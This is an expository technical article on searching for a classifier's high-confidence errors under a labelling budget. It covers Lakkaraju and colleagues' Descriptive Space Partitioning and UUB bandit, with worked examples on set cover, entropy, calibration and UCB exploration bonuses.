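# Bandit and coverage-based search for a classifier's confident errors

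## The search problem: confident errors and a limited number of labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. With each label, most classifiers also output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should show how likely the label is to be right. A user who sees a low score knows to check the label, but some errors have high scores. Researchers call these errors *unknown unknowns*, and call errors with low scores *known unknowns*. The classifier's scores give little help in finding unknown unknowns, so people have to label cases, which takes time and money. The search problem is to choose which unlabelled cases a person should look at, given a fixed number of labels.

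Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues presented what they believed was the first algorithm for this problem in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016, published at AAAI in 2017). In their example, the training data (the labelled examples from which a classifier learns) contain only black dogs and only white and brown cats. The features (the recorded properties of each image) include nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and colour. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these data, so a classifier might learn to use only colour. It would then label one white dog after another as a cat, with high confidence, because no training example contradicted the colour rule.

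Confident errors tend to stay hidden. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a setup in which a person checks a photo only if the model is unsure of it, so nobody checks the confident errors. These errors may not come to light later either. A bank eventually learns of card fraud it missed because the customer complains. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, contrasts this with a firm that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If the classifier labels such a page harmless, the firm will usually never find out.

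### The task

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box. The searcher sees the label and confidence for each case but has no access to the classifier's inner workings or training data. People who rent a ready-made classifier over the web and run it on their own data are usually in this position, and *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) takes up the same task with these users in mind.

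The searcher first chooses a *critical class* and a *confidence threshold*. The critical class is the predicted label whose false positives are serious. In the animal example it is "cat", the label that white dogs wrongly receive. In the hate-speech example it is "harmless", because the critical class is the label the classifier assigns, even when the searcher is looking for cases that truly belong to another class. The confidence threshold, τ, is the score above which a prediction counts as confident. Lakkaraju and colleagues set it to 0.65. This is not a high threshold with only two classes, since the winning label normally scores at least 0.5, and it affects what the search finds.

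The *pool* is then every unlabelled case that the classifier assigned to the critical class with confidence above τ. A case in the pool is an unknown unknown if its true label is a different class. To find out, the searcher asks the *oracle*, the person or process that gives a case's true label. The basic method assumes the oracle's answers are correct. If the oracle is a crowd of error-prone workers, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest repeated labelling, but they leave that to future work. The *budget*, B, is the number of questions the searcher may ask. Lakkaraju and colleagues set B to 20% of the pool in their experiments, so a pool of 1,000 cases would allow 200 questions.

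What remains is to say what counts as a good search. A *utility* is the number that the search tries to maximise, and Lakkaraju and colleagues define it case by case:

u(x) = 1[x is an unknown unknown] − γ × cost(x)

The first term is 1 if the oracle's answer reveals an error and 0 otherwise. The cost, between 0 and 1, reflects the effort of labelling. They set it to 1 for every image and made it increase with the number of words for texts. The constant γ, also between 0 and 1, weights the cost, and they used 0.2. An image that is an unknown unknown therefore has a utility of 0.8, and an image that the classifier got right has a utility of −0.2. The task is to choose B cases from the pool, one after another, to maximize the sum of their utilities. When every case has the same cost, this means finding as many errors as the budget allows. Bansal and Weld dispute that the number of errors found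 is the right objective, but they keep the rest of the set-up.

The searcher sees each case's label before choosing the next case, so an error found early can change all the later choices. A method that chooses every case in advance can't use this information.

The term "unknown unknown" also has a wider sense. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use it for kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in a developer's tests of, say, a coding agent, and they bound the probability that the next output contains one. Their definition involves no confidence score, whereas in the search problem an unknown unknown is a single misclassified case with a score above τ.

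### Random and most-uncertain sampling

Two strategies need almost no machinery, and any cleverer method has to beat them to be worth using.

*Random sampling* labels B cases drawn at random from the pool. The expected number of errors found is B times the share of errors in the pool. If 50 of 1,000 cases are errors, 200 labels will find about 10. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) point out in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* that a random sample from an evaluation dataset can be used to estimate accuracy and similar measures, but may miss rare errors.

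Random sampling can be a very slow way to find confident errors. Attenberg and colleagues suppose that one web page in a thousand contains hate speech and that the classifier gets 95% of each kind of page right. (Their text has "95% error rate", but the numbers only work if 95% is the accuracy.) One page in 20,000 is then hate speech that the classifier labeled harmless, so a reviewer must read about 20,000 random pages to find one, including around 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech. Sampling only from pages labeled harmless hardly helps, since the reviewer must still read roughly 19,000 pages to find one.

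*Most-uncertain sampling* ranks the pool by confidence score and labels the B cases with the lowest scores, starting just above τ. The idea comes from active learning, a family of methods that choose which cases to label in order to train a better classifier. It can work well for that purpose because borderline cases help a classifier learn where to draw the line between classes. In an experiment in *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026), two rules of this kind gave mean test errors of about 0.171 and 0.173 when labels covered 10% of the data, a substantial improvement on random labelling. By 30%, the advantage had almost disappeared, and all the procedures compared were within about 0.0008 of each other.

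The searcher instead wants to find where a finished classifier fails without warning. Attenberg and colleagues complain that strategies of this sort "look exactly where we don't want to look." They concede that sampling only the low-confidence region would produce the largest number of errors, but every one would be a known unknown, a near miss already marked by its low score. Limiting the pool to cases above a confidence threshold reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Every error in the pool counts as "unknown" by definition, but an error at 0.66 is much less surprising than one at 0.97, and most-uncertain sampling starts with the cases near 0.66. If the white dogs all score 0.95 and 600 other cases score less, a search limited to 200 labels will end long before it reaches the dogs.

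### Calibration, and the errors one should expect

How surprising an error is depends on whether the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reports that a 110-layer image network had average confidence well above its accuracy, while a much older 5-layer network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

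If a classifier is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is 0.65, 35 of every 100 cases scored right at the threshold will be wrong. All 35 meet the definition of an unknown unknown, but none reveals a fault, since errors are expected at that rate. At a confidence of 0.95, 5 in every 100 will still be wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, made this objection to the earlier work: if errors occur at the rate that the scores imply, finding them shows only that the model performs as expected. They proposed looking instead for *overconfidence*, the amount by which confidence exceeds the actual rate of correct predictions. If a group of cases is scored at 0.95 but only 60% are right, its overconfidence is 0.35.

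Calibration also explains why most-uncertain sampling is hard to beat. If the classifier is calibrated and the searcher knows only the cases' scores, each case is an error with probability one minus its confidence, so no strategy can expect to find more errors than labeling the lowest-confidence cases first. A method that finds more errors on average must be using information that the scores leave out.

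Even when a classifier is calibrated, a search can often find its confident errors faster than random sampling, because calibration is an average over all cases with the same score and the errors may be concentrated in one group. For example, a pool might contain 950 cats and 50 white dogs, all classified as cats with a score of 0.95. The classifier is right on 95% of the pool, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong on every white dog. Most-uncertain sampling can't rank these cases because their scores are identical. Random sampling would need about 20 labels to find each white dog. A searcher who noticed that the first error was a white dog, and then requested labels only for similar animals, could ideally find the other 49 with the next 49 labels.

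Bennette and colleagues built this distinction into their experiments by first calibrating all their classifiers with temperature scaling, a simple correction to the scores that uses a labelled validation set. They did this so that the errors they found would be systematic and not caused by badly scaled scores.

Correcting the scores beforehand is only a partial safeguard, though, because unknown unknowns typically arise when the cases in use differ from the training data, and confidence is least dependable then. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the example of a hospital applying a diagnostic model to a new population. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured the effect on six families of image classifier. The newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094, which temperature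 scaling cut to 0.016. When the researchers corrupted the images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in old and new models alike. The older models, already overconfident, became extremely so, while most of the newer ones moved closer to calibration. Under the most severe corruptions, recalibrating EVA, one of the newer models, made its calibration worse. So the old finding that neural networks are overconfident no longer holds for all models, but someone applying a classifier to unfamiliar data still cannot assume its scores are accurate.

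### Learning where to look

The white-dog searcher used an answer to decide the next question, which neither simple strategy does. Lakkaraju and colleagues turn this into a procedure by dividing the pool into regions, groups of cases with similar features and confidence, and then treating the choice among regions as a *multi-armed bandit* problem.

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by spending coins on it. Each machine is called an "arm". In the search for errors, the arms are the regions, a coin is one question to the oracle, and a payoff is an answer that reveals an unknown unknown. Pulling an arm means drawing a random case from that region and asking for its true label.

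The gambler can spend each coin on the machine that has paid best so far, which is called *exploiting*, or on a machine about which little is known, which is called *exploring* and may reveal a better one. A searcher who exploits from the first find onwards may keep sampling a mediocre region and never try one with more errors, because early draws can mislead. A region where 30% of the cases are errors will show none in the first three draws about a third of the time. A searcher who only explores spreads the labels evenly and does little better than random sampling. Bandit algorithms are rules for dividing the budget between the two. They favour regions with a good record but still return to those with too few draws to judge.

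None of this helps unless errors in one place can be used to predict errors nearby. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore state two assumptions that their method depends on, neither of which is guaranteed to hold on a new dataset.

1. Unknown unknowns that come from biased training data occur in specific portions of the feature space and not at random. (Feature space is the space in which each case is a point and similar cases lie close together.) White dogs are the model case: leaving them out of the training data produces errors that all sit in one clump.
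2. The available features can characterise the different kinds of unknown unknown, even though the bias in the training data kept the classifier from making use of them.

An earlier game for humans, Beat the Machine, supported the first assumption. Attenberg and colleagues paid web workers to submit pages that a classifier would get wrong, with the highest pay for the most confident mistakes. They found that the errors formed coherent areas that the classifier missed systematically.

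The second assumption is that the features used in the search can separate the classifier's errors from its correct predictions. They need not be the features the classifier uses, which the user of a black box may not know. If the only recorded feature were colour, white dogs and white cats would fall into the same region, and finding one white dog would not help choose which other white animal to ask about next. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that no learning algorithm would do better than blind search under those conditions.

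## Dividing the cases into regions

A bandit can choose among regions only after the cases have been divided into them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) do this with Descriptive Space Partitioning (DSP) in *Discovering Blind Spots of Predictive Models*, the preprint of their AAAI paper. The idea is that a classifier that got one case in a region wrong probably used the same logic on the others and got them wrong too. DSP uses only features and scores, so it uses none of the label budget.

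### Candidate patterns

DSP describes each region by a *pattern*, a list of feature conditions that must all hold. For a film review, the features record which words occur, so a pattern might be "contains *slow* and contains *plot*". For a photograph, they record which super-pixels (small patches of similar, adjoining pixels) are present. A pattern covers every pool case that meets all its conditions, and one case can meet several patterns.

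The candidate patterns come from an off-the-shelf algorithm such as Apriori. Apriori finds the single conditions that hold for many cases, combines them into pairs, keeps the pairs that hold for many cases, and then goes on to triples. It can drop rare patterns early because an extra condition never makes a pattern cover more cases.

Each region comes with a pattern that shows a person what kind of cases it contains. In the image data, the super-pixels for three regions showed white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that an engineer who finds many errors in one region could withhold the classifier's predictions for new cases that fall there.

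Many later methods lack this readability. They are called *slice discovery* methods, where a slice is a group of cases on which a model does badly. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), methods such as Domino and FACTS look for groups among embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents its inputs, and the resulting groups often match no concept that a person would recognise. *CB-SLICE* (2026) recovers readable descriptions with a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts human-named concepts and then derives the class from them. It separates errors caused by misjudged concepts from errors on rare combinations of correctly judged ones. For example, a misclassified white dog would be the second kind of error if the network recognised both the whiteness and the dog's nose. The method requires extra computation to train the concept bottleneck model and a set of concepts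 to train it on.

### The weight of a pattern

DSP uses five quantities to compute a weight for each candidate pattern q, and a low weight means the pattern is good. A pattern's centre is the average of the cases it covers, d is a distance between two cases' features, and d′ is a distance between two confidence scores.

- **g1, feature distance within the region:** the sum of d(x, centre of q) over the cases x that q covers.
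- **g2, feature distance between regions:** for the same cases, the sum of d(x, centre of q′) over every other candidate pattern q′.
- **g3, confidence distance within the region:** the sum of d′ between each covered case's score and the pattern's mean score.
- **g4, confidence distance between regions:** the sum of d′ between each covered case's score and the mean score of every other candidate.
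- **g5, pattern length:** the number of conditions in q.

The weight combines them, with constants λ1 to λ5 that set how much each one matters:

weight(q) = λ1·g1(q) − λ2·g2(q) + λ3·g3(q) − λ4·g4(q) + λ5·g5(q)

A pattern therefore does well if its cases resemble one another, differ from the cases under other patterns, and fit a short description. The sums in g2 and g4 run over all the candidates, including those that DSP never uses. This lets DSP compute every weight once, before it chooses any patterns, but a pattern also gets credit for being far from candidates that never become regions.

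To choose the constants, Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the test cases that the classifier had assigned to the critical class. They then used coordinate descent, which changes one constant at a time, to look for the values that minimized the total weight of the chosen patterns.

### Choosing the patterns

DSP has to pick a set of patterns that covers every case in the pool with the smallest total weight:

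minimise Σ f(q) × weight(q), where f(q) is 1 if DSP keeps pattern q and 0 if it does not, and every case meets at least one kept pattern

This has the form of the *weighted set cover* problem, which is NP-hard: nobody knows a method that solves all large instances exactly in a reasonable time. DSP uses a greedy rule instead. At each step it computes, for every remaining pattern,

(number of cases the pattern would newly cover) ÷ weight(q)

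and keeps the pattern with the largest ratio. It then strikes out the newly covered cases and repeats until none are left.

A small example in *Greedy Set Cover*, a section of an online textbook, shows how the rule behaves. Read as a pool, it has five cases, a to e, and four patterns:

| Pattern | Cases it covers | Weight | First ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | a, b, c | 3 | 1 |
| P2 | b, d, e | 4 | 0.75 |
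| P3 | a, b | 1 | 2 |
| P4 | a, c | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the rule breaks the tie by taking P3. Only c, d and e remain uncovered, so P4 now has a ratio of 1 (one new case for a weight of 1), P2 has 0.5 and P1 has a third. The rule takes P4 and then P2, for a total weight of 6. But P2 and P4 alone cover all five cases, for a total weight of 5. The greedy rule took P3 because it tied for the highest ratio at that step, and the later choices made it unnecessary.

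Kept patterns can overlap, as P2 and P3 do on case b. DSP assigns such a case to the pattern with the nearest centre. Every case still meets its own region's description, but a region may not contain every case that meets its description. The weights used to choose the patterns describe them as they were before the overlaps were removed.

### The ln N guarantee

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the greedy rule gives a "ln N approximation", where N is the number of cases in the pool, so the total weight of its solution is at most about ln N times the smallest possible. For a pool of 1,000 cases, ln N is about 6.9. This bound is loose, but Young (2008) reports in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* that, under likely assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better one.

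In Young's proof, the weight of each pattern the greedy rule keeps is split evenly among the cases it newly covers, and each case's share is called its charge. Suppose a pattern in the best possible cover has weight w and k cases. Just before the greedy rule covers the first of those cases, all k are uncovered, so it could choose this pattern at a weight of w/k per newly covered case. It always chooses the pattern with the lowest such weight, so the first case's charge is at most w/k. Similarly, the next case's charge is at most w/(k − 1), and so on up to w for the last. The charges on this pattern's cases therefore add up to at most w × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), where the sum in brackets is roughly ln k. Adding up over all the patterns in the best cover gives the result. In the example, the largest pattern has three cases, so the bound is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 9.2, and the greedy rule's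 cover has a total weight of 6.

All of this assumes that no weight is negative. Young states this when defining the problem. *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem* (Chvátal, 1979), which extended the theorem from equal to unequal weights, assumes positive weights. DSP's weights subtract g2 and g4, so they may be negative.

The weights could easily fall below zero. Suppose a pattern covers 10 cases, each at distance 1 from the pattern's own centre and distance 2 from the centres of 100 other candidates. Then g1 is 10 and g2 is 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000. If the other three terms are negligible, the weight is negative unless λ2 is less than 1/200 of λ1. The search Lakkaraju and colleagues used to set the constants would also have pushed the weights towards negative values, unless it capped or rescaled the constants. This is because the simplest way to make the total weight small is to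 raise λ2 and λ4, which multiply the subtracted terms.

Negative weights break both the greedy rule and the theorem. Suppose two patterns each have weight −5, and one would cover 10 new cases while the other would cover one. Their ratios of new cases to weight are −2 and −0.2, so the rule picks the second, which has the larger ratio. A pattern that covers nothing new has a ratio of 0 and beats both. Any useful pattern with a positive weight beats every pattern with a negative weight, even though choosing the negative ones would lower the total. The guarantee also stops making sense, because if the smallest possible total is −100, 6.9 times that is −690, which is lower than the minimum.

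*Greedy Set Cover* treats the restriction to positive weights as minor and leaves the extension to arbitrary weights as an exercise. The natural solution is to keep every pattern with a weight of zero or less, since these never raise the total, and then cover the remaining cases greedily. This works for an exact algorithm, but the ratio guarantee fails when the optimum is negative. It would also work poorly for DSP, since it could keep hundreds of overlapping patterns and cut the pool into fragments. Adding a large enough constant to every weight would make them all positive, so the theorem would apply, but to a different objective. That objective adds a fixed penalty for each region and so favours having fewer of them.

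So the guarantee holds for DSP only when the constants happen to leave every weight positive. Even then, it concerns the total weight, which contains no information about errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues used experiments to determine whether the regions group the errors together.

### Four datasets with confident errors

The experiments needed classifiers with many confident errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues produced these errors either by removing particular kinds of case from the training data or by testing the classifier on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on.

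| Dataset | Size | Critical class | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: sentences from film reviews | 10,000 | positive | Training half lacks some groups of negative sentences |
| Subjectivity: subjective and objective sentences about films | 10,000 | objective | Training half lacks some groups of sentences, as above |
| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
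| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | cat | Training half has only black dogs and only cats that are not black |

For the sentiment data, the researchers picked the groups to delete at random. A classifier trained without a certain kind of complaint hasn't learned to connect its wording with a bad review, and may label such complaints positive with high confidence. The subjectivity data work the same way, except that the classifier labels opinion as fact. Lakkaraju and colleagues say these sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes, while Bansal and Weld, who had to rebuild all four datasets because the originals were never released, describe them as a mixture of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and IMDb plot summaries.

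The photographs recreate the white-dog example, so the errors in the pool are dogs that are not black. The same bias should also make black cats look like dogs, but those mistakes are outside the pool, so no search would find them.

Only the Amazon data contain errors that nobody planted. They arise because a word's connotation can depend on the product. For example, "predictable" is fine in a review of a battery but damning in a review of a novel. These errors need not be close together, whereas planted gaps, such as the missing white dogs, produce clusters of errors, which favour any method that looks for clusters.

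The main results are for decision trees, which classify cases by testing one feature at a time. Each path through a tree is a list of feature conditions, and all cases that follow the same path receive the same score. DSP's patterns therefore suit decision trees well, perhaps better than they would suit a neural network.

### Measuring whether the errors gather

If every region had the same share of errors, choosing among regions would be no better than drawing at random. To measure how far a partition departs from this, Lakkaraju and colleagues count the unknown unknowns in each region and compute the *entropy* of the counts. If s(p) is region p's share of all the unknown unknowns in the pool, then

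entropy = −Σ s(p) × log₂ s(p)

where a region without errors adds nothing. Suppose four regions contain 8, 1, 1 and 0 errors. The shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92 bits. If the regions contained 3 errors each, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four regions. Lower is better, because it means that fewer regions hold most of the errors.

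Lakkaraju and colleagues compared DSP with *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups settle. They ran it in three forms:

- *kmeans-features* groups cases by their features alone.
- *kmeans-conf* groups cases by their confidence scores alone.
- *kmeans-both* groups cases by confidence, then divides them by features.

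DSP had the lowest entropy on all four datasets, and the k-means versions that used only features or only scores did much worse. Lakkaraju and colleagues credit DSP's joint treatment of features and confidence, which is plausible because kmeans-both came closer. But DSP differs from k-means in other ways, such as its use of patterns. Running DSP with λ3 and λ4 set to zero would have isolated the contribution of the scores.

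A more basic weakness of the comparison is that entropy depends on the number of regions. Its maximum for K regions is log₂ K, which is 2 bits for four regions and 4 bits for sixteen. Putting the entire pool into one region would give an entropy of zero, the best possible value, but would be useless for a search. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report how many regions each method produced, so some of DSP's advantage over k-means could come from producing fewer regions.

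Region sizes matter too. If a pool of 1,000 cases with 10 errors is divided at random into regions of 790, 100, 100 and 10 cases, the expected numbers of errors are 7.9, 1, 1 and 0.1, so a split of 8, 1, 1 and 0 would be ordinary. Its entropy is the same 0.92 bits as before, but errors are about as dense in the large region as in the whole pool, so a searcher would gain almost nothing by concentrating on it.

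A second test removes both problems. For each method, Lakkaraju and colleagues built a matching random partition by shuffling the cases among the regions while keeping the number of regions and the size of each one. Any difference in entropy between the two partitions must then come from which cases the method put together. Researchers make a similar correction when they compare clusterings. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes subtracting the score expected from a random model, then rescaling so that identical clusterings score 1.

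Every method had lower entropy than its own random counterpart. DSP's entropy was about 32–37% lower on every dataset, including the Amazon reviews and the three datasets with planted errors. For example, if the random partition had an entropy of 3 bits, as when errors are spread evenly over eight regions, a 35% reduction would give 1.95 bits, which corresponds to an even spread over about four.

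This is the best evidence that DSP's regions carry information about errors. It is weaker evidence that DSP is the best way to draw them, because Lakkaraju and colleagues report the percentage only for DSP. Without the same figure for kmeans-both, it is unclear how much of DSP's lead remains after accounting for the number and sizes of the regions.

The test also needs the true label of every case in the pool, which the researchers had and a searcher does not.

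## A bandit that chooses the next region

DSP's regions hold different shares of errors, and the searcher does not know in advance which hold the most. To find out, Lakkaraju and colleagues use Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB), an algorithm that treats each region as an arm and requests labels one at a time within the label budget.

### The procedure

Suppose DSP has produced K regions. UUB spends its first K questions drawing one random case from each. After that it repeats the same steps until the budget runs out:

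1. For every region, compute the average utility of the cases drawn so far, and add an exploration bonus that is larger for regions with fewer draws.
2. Choose the region with the largest sum.
3. Draw a random case from that region and ask the oracle for its true label.
4. Record the utility of the answer and remove the case from the region.

With the utility defined earlier, an answer about an image is worth 0.8 if it reveals an error and −0.2 if it doesn't. For texts, the labelling cost rises from 0 for the shortest text in the dataset to 1 for the longest, so an error is worth 1 in the shortest review and 0.8 in the longest. A region's average therefore depends partly on the length of its texts, and the bandit slightly favours regions with short ones. The budget counts questions, regardless of text length. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a budget on total cost as an extension.

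The budget is 20% of the pool, so if the regions contain five cases or fewer on average, the first round uses up every question before the bandit chooses any regions.

### Regret

Bandit researchers judge an algorithm by its *cumulative regret*, the total utility an optimal policy would collect minus the total the algorithm collects. The optimal policy is that of a hypothetical searcher who knows every region's expected utility and always draws from the best one.

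Suppose a region contains 20 images, all of them errors, and the budget is 20 questions. The optimal policy earns 20 × 0.8 = 16. An algorithm that finds 12 errors and spends the other 8 questions on images that aren't errors earns 12 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 8, so its regret is 8, the number of errors it missed. When every case costs the same, the cost cancels out, and regret is how many fewer errors the algorithm found than the optimal policy did.

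Even the optimal policy samples at random within a region, so it finds few errors if the regions are poorly chosen, and a mediocre bandit can then have low regret. Regret can therefore be used to compare bandits that share the same regions, but not to judge the regions themselves.

### UCB and its exploration bonus

UUB adapts a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the version that most later work starts from. After one draw from each region, it chooses the region with the largest value of

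average utility + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of questions asked so far and n is the number of them spent on that region. After 100 questions, a region with 4 draws has a bonus of about 1.52, and a region with 25 draws has a bonus of about 0.61.

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If payoffs lie in a range of width 1, the chance that the average of n draws falls below the true mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Substituting the bonus for ε gives 1/t⁴, or one in 100 million after 100 questions. The region's true mean therefore almost never exceeds the average plus the bonus. A region can score highly because its average is high, or because it has had so few draws that its true mean might still be high. The inequality also holds when the searcher removes each case after drawing it (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015, *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*).

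UCB's regret guarantee is of no use for a search of this size. Cesa-Bianchi's slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give an upper bound on the regret after n plays of (8K/Δ) × ln n + 5K, where K is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between the best arm's mean and the second-best arm's. With 20 regions, a gap of 0.3 and 200 questions, the bound is about 2,900, but the regret can't exceed 200 because each question loses at most 1.

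### Discounting old results

UCB is designed for arms whose average reward stays fixed. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study the case where rewards change abruptly at unknown times. Their examples include a radio user looking for a free channel and a website choosing which news stories to show. After a change, an arm's past rewards may be a poor guide to its current average. With fixed average rewards, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, but when the averages can change, no policy can guarantee growth slower than the square root of that number.

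One remedy is *discounted UCB*, which gives older results less weight. Garivier and Moulines write the discount factor as γ, which already stands for the weight on labelling cost, so δ will do here. A result from s questions ago gets weight δ^s. The weights of a region's draws add up to N, which takes the place of the number of draws:

- average = (sum of weight × utility over the region's draws) ÷ N
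- bonus = √(2 ln(sum of N over all regions) / N)

With δ = 1, every weight is 1, so the formulas reduce to those of UCB. A *sliding window* is a cruder version that uses only the most recent results.

Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that searching for errors also changes the payoffs. Drawing a case removes it from its region, which alters the share of errors among the cases that remain. They conclude that UCB is unsuitable. Discounted UCB is closer to what they want, but somebody has to choose δ in advance. UUB replaces δ with a weight that needs no choosing:

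weight of an earlier draw = cases left in the region now ÷ cases left just after that draw

This is the ratio in their formula. Their explanation in words inverts it, which would give old draws more weight than new ones.

The UUB weight removes a parameter and changes only when the searcher draws from its region. Discounted UCB shrinks a region's weights every time the searcher asks a question in any region. That suits radio channels, which can become busy while nobody is using them. A region's contents change only when the searcher draws from it, so the UUB weight fits this problem better.

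Suppose a region has 10 cases and no labelling cost. The searcher has drawn four of them, with results 1, 1, 0 and 1, so 6 are left.

| Draw | Result | Cases left just after the draw | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |

The weights add up to 3.27. The three draws that found errors account for 2.42 of this, so the discounted average is 2.42 ÷ 3.27, or about 0.74, compared with a plain average of 0.75.

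The formula is undefined once a region runs out of cases. After the tenth draw from a region of ten cases, the first nine weights are 0 and the last is 0/0, so neither the average nor the bonus can be computed. The published pseudocode takes the maximum over all K regions and has no step for this situation, so anyone implementing UUB has to drop empty regions. Regions with a single case are empty after the first round.

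### Does a region's error rate fall as the search goes on?

The reason for discounting is that taking errors out of a region leaves fewer behind. But the searcher also takes out cases that are not errors, which leaves the remaining errors more concentrated. The calculation below, which Lakkaraju and colleagues do not make, shows that these two effects cancel on average.

Suppose a region has n cases left and m of them are errors. The next draw is an error with probability m/n, which leaves a rate of (m − 1)/(n − 1). Otherwise, with probability (n − m)/n, the rate becomes m/(n − 1). The expected new rate is

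(m/n) × (m − 1)/(n − 1) + ((n − m)/n) × m/(n − 1) = m/n

which is the old rate. If 5 of 10 cases are errors, the rate after one draw is either 4/9 or 5/9, with equal chances, and the average is still a half.

Bardenet and Maillard prove a more general result about drawing without replacement from a finite set of numbers. The expected value of the next draw is the mean of the numbers still in the set. A suitably scaled sum of the past deviations is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The mean of the remaining numbers therefore rises or falls by chance but has no trend, so a discount has no downward drift to track.

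Individual regions do become depleted. If the ten-case region began with 5 errors, the results 1, 1, 0, 1 leave only 2 errors among 6 cases, a rate of 0.33, and the searcher's average of 0.75 is far too high. But the searcher doesn't know how many errors the region began with. If there were 8, then 5 of the remaining 6 cases are errors, and 0.75 is too low.

Giving recent draws more weight doesn't help with this, because the order of the results contains no information about what is left. The sequences 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 are equally likely when the draws are random, and they leave the same number of errors behind, but UUB gives the first an average of 0.74 and the second 0.80. A better correction for lucky streaks would pull each region's average towards the whole pool's error rate, most strongly in regions with few draws. Thompson sampling, a bandit method that keeps a probability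 distribution over each arm's payoff, can do this through its starting assumptions.

So discounting here loses information without a matching benefit. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) explains that a short sliding window keeps discarding useful observations, while a long one can preserve misleading observations from before a change. If the payoffs have no trend, the player mostly loses useful observations. The loss is small for UUB, though. The four weights in the example give an average about as precise as one from 3.9 equally weighted draws.

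### How the discount affects the bonus

The discount has a larger effect on the exploration bonus, because the sum of the weights replaces the number of draws. In a region of 10 cases, this sum rises from 2.65 after three draws to 3.98 after six, then falls to 2.83 after nine. UUB therefore gives a region with one case left about the same bonus as one with three draws.

Suppose the searcher has asked ten questions in three regions, again with no labelling cost. Regions A and B both returned 1, 1, 0 and 1, but A started with 10 cases and B with 100. Region C started with 40 cases, and the classifier was right on both cases drawn from it.

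| Region | Cases at the start | Errors / draws | UCB sum | UUB average | UUB bonus | UUB sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 / 4 | 1.82 | 0.74 | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| B | 100 | 3 / 4 | 1.82 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.81 |
| C | 40 | 0 / 2 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

UCB ranks A and B equally, while UUB chooses A, the region closer to running out. UUB's discount is meant to account for depletion, but it lowers A's average by 0.01 and raises its bonus by about 0.09.

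This may be why UUB did better than UCB in the experiments. Regions with good results get the most draws, so their UCB bonus shrinks fastest, and UCB soon leaves them to try regions with worse results. UUB's bonus shrinks more slowly in regions where it has drawn a large share of the cases, so UUB stays in good regions longer and could easily find more errors on a small budget. Comparing UUB with a version of UCB that has a smaller bonus would test this explanation.

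### UUB against other bandits

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared UUB with other bandits on the four datasets described above, with decision trees as the classifiers, and averaged UUB's results over 100 runs. All the bandits worked with the regions that DSP had produced. UUB's rivals were:

- *random*, which picks any region at each step;
- *greedy*, which picks the region with the best average so far;
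- *ε-greedy*, which usually does the same but sometimes picks a region at random;
- *UCB*, and a variant called UCB_f for payoffs that change slowly;
- *sliding-window UCB*;
- *discounted UCB*, with δ set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

UUB had the lowest cumulative regret on the photographs, the sentiment data and the subjectivity data. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with δ = 0.5 had slightly lower regret. UCB and UCB_f had higher regret than UUB and discounted UCB. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that discounted UCB's performance depended on δ, while UUB has no such parameter.

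These results appear as plotted curves without a table of values, so the ranking is clear but the sizes of the gaps are not. If the gaps are small, the choice between UUB and UCB matters much less than the quality of the regions.

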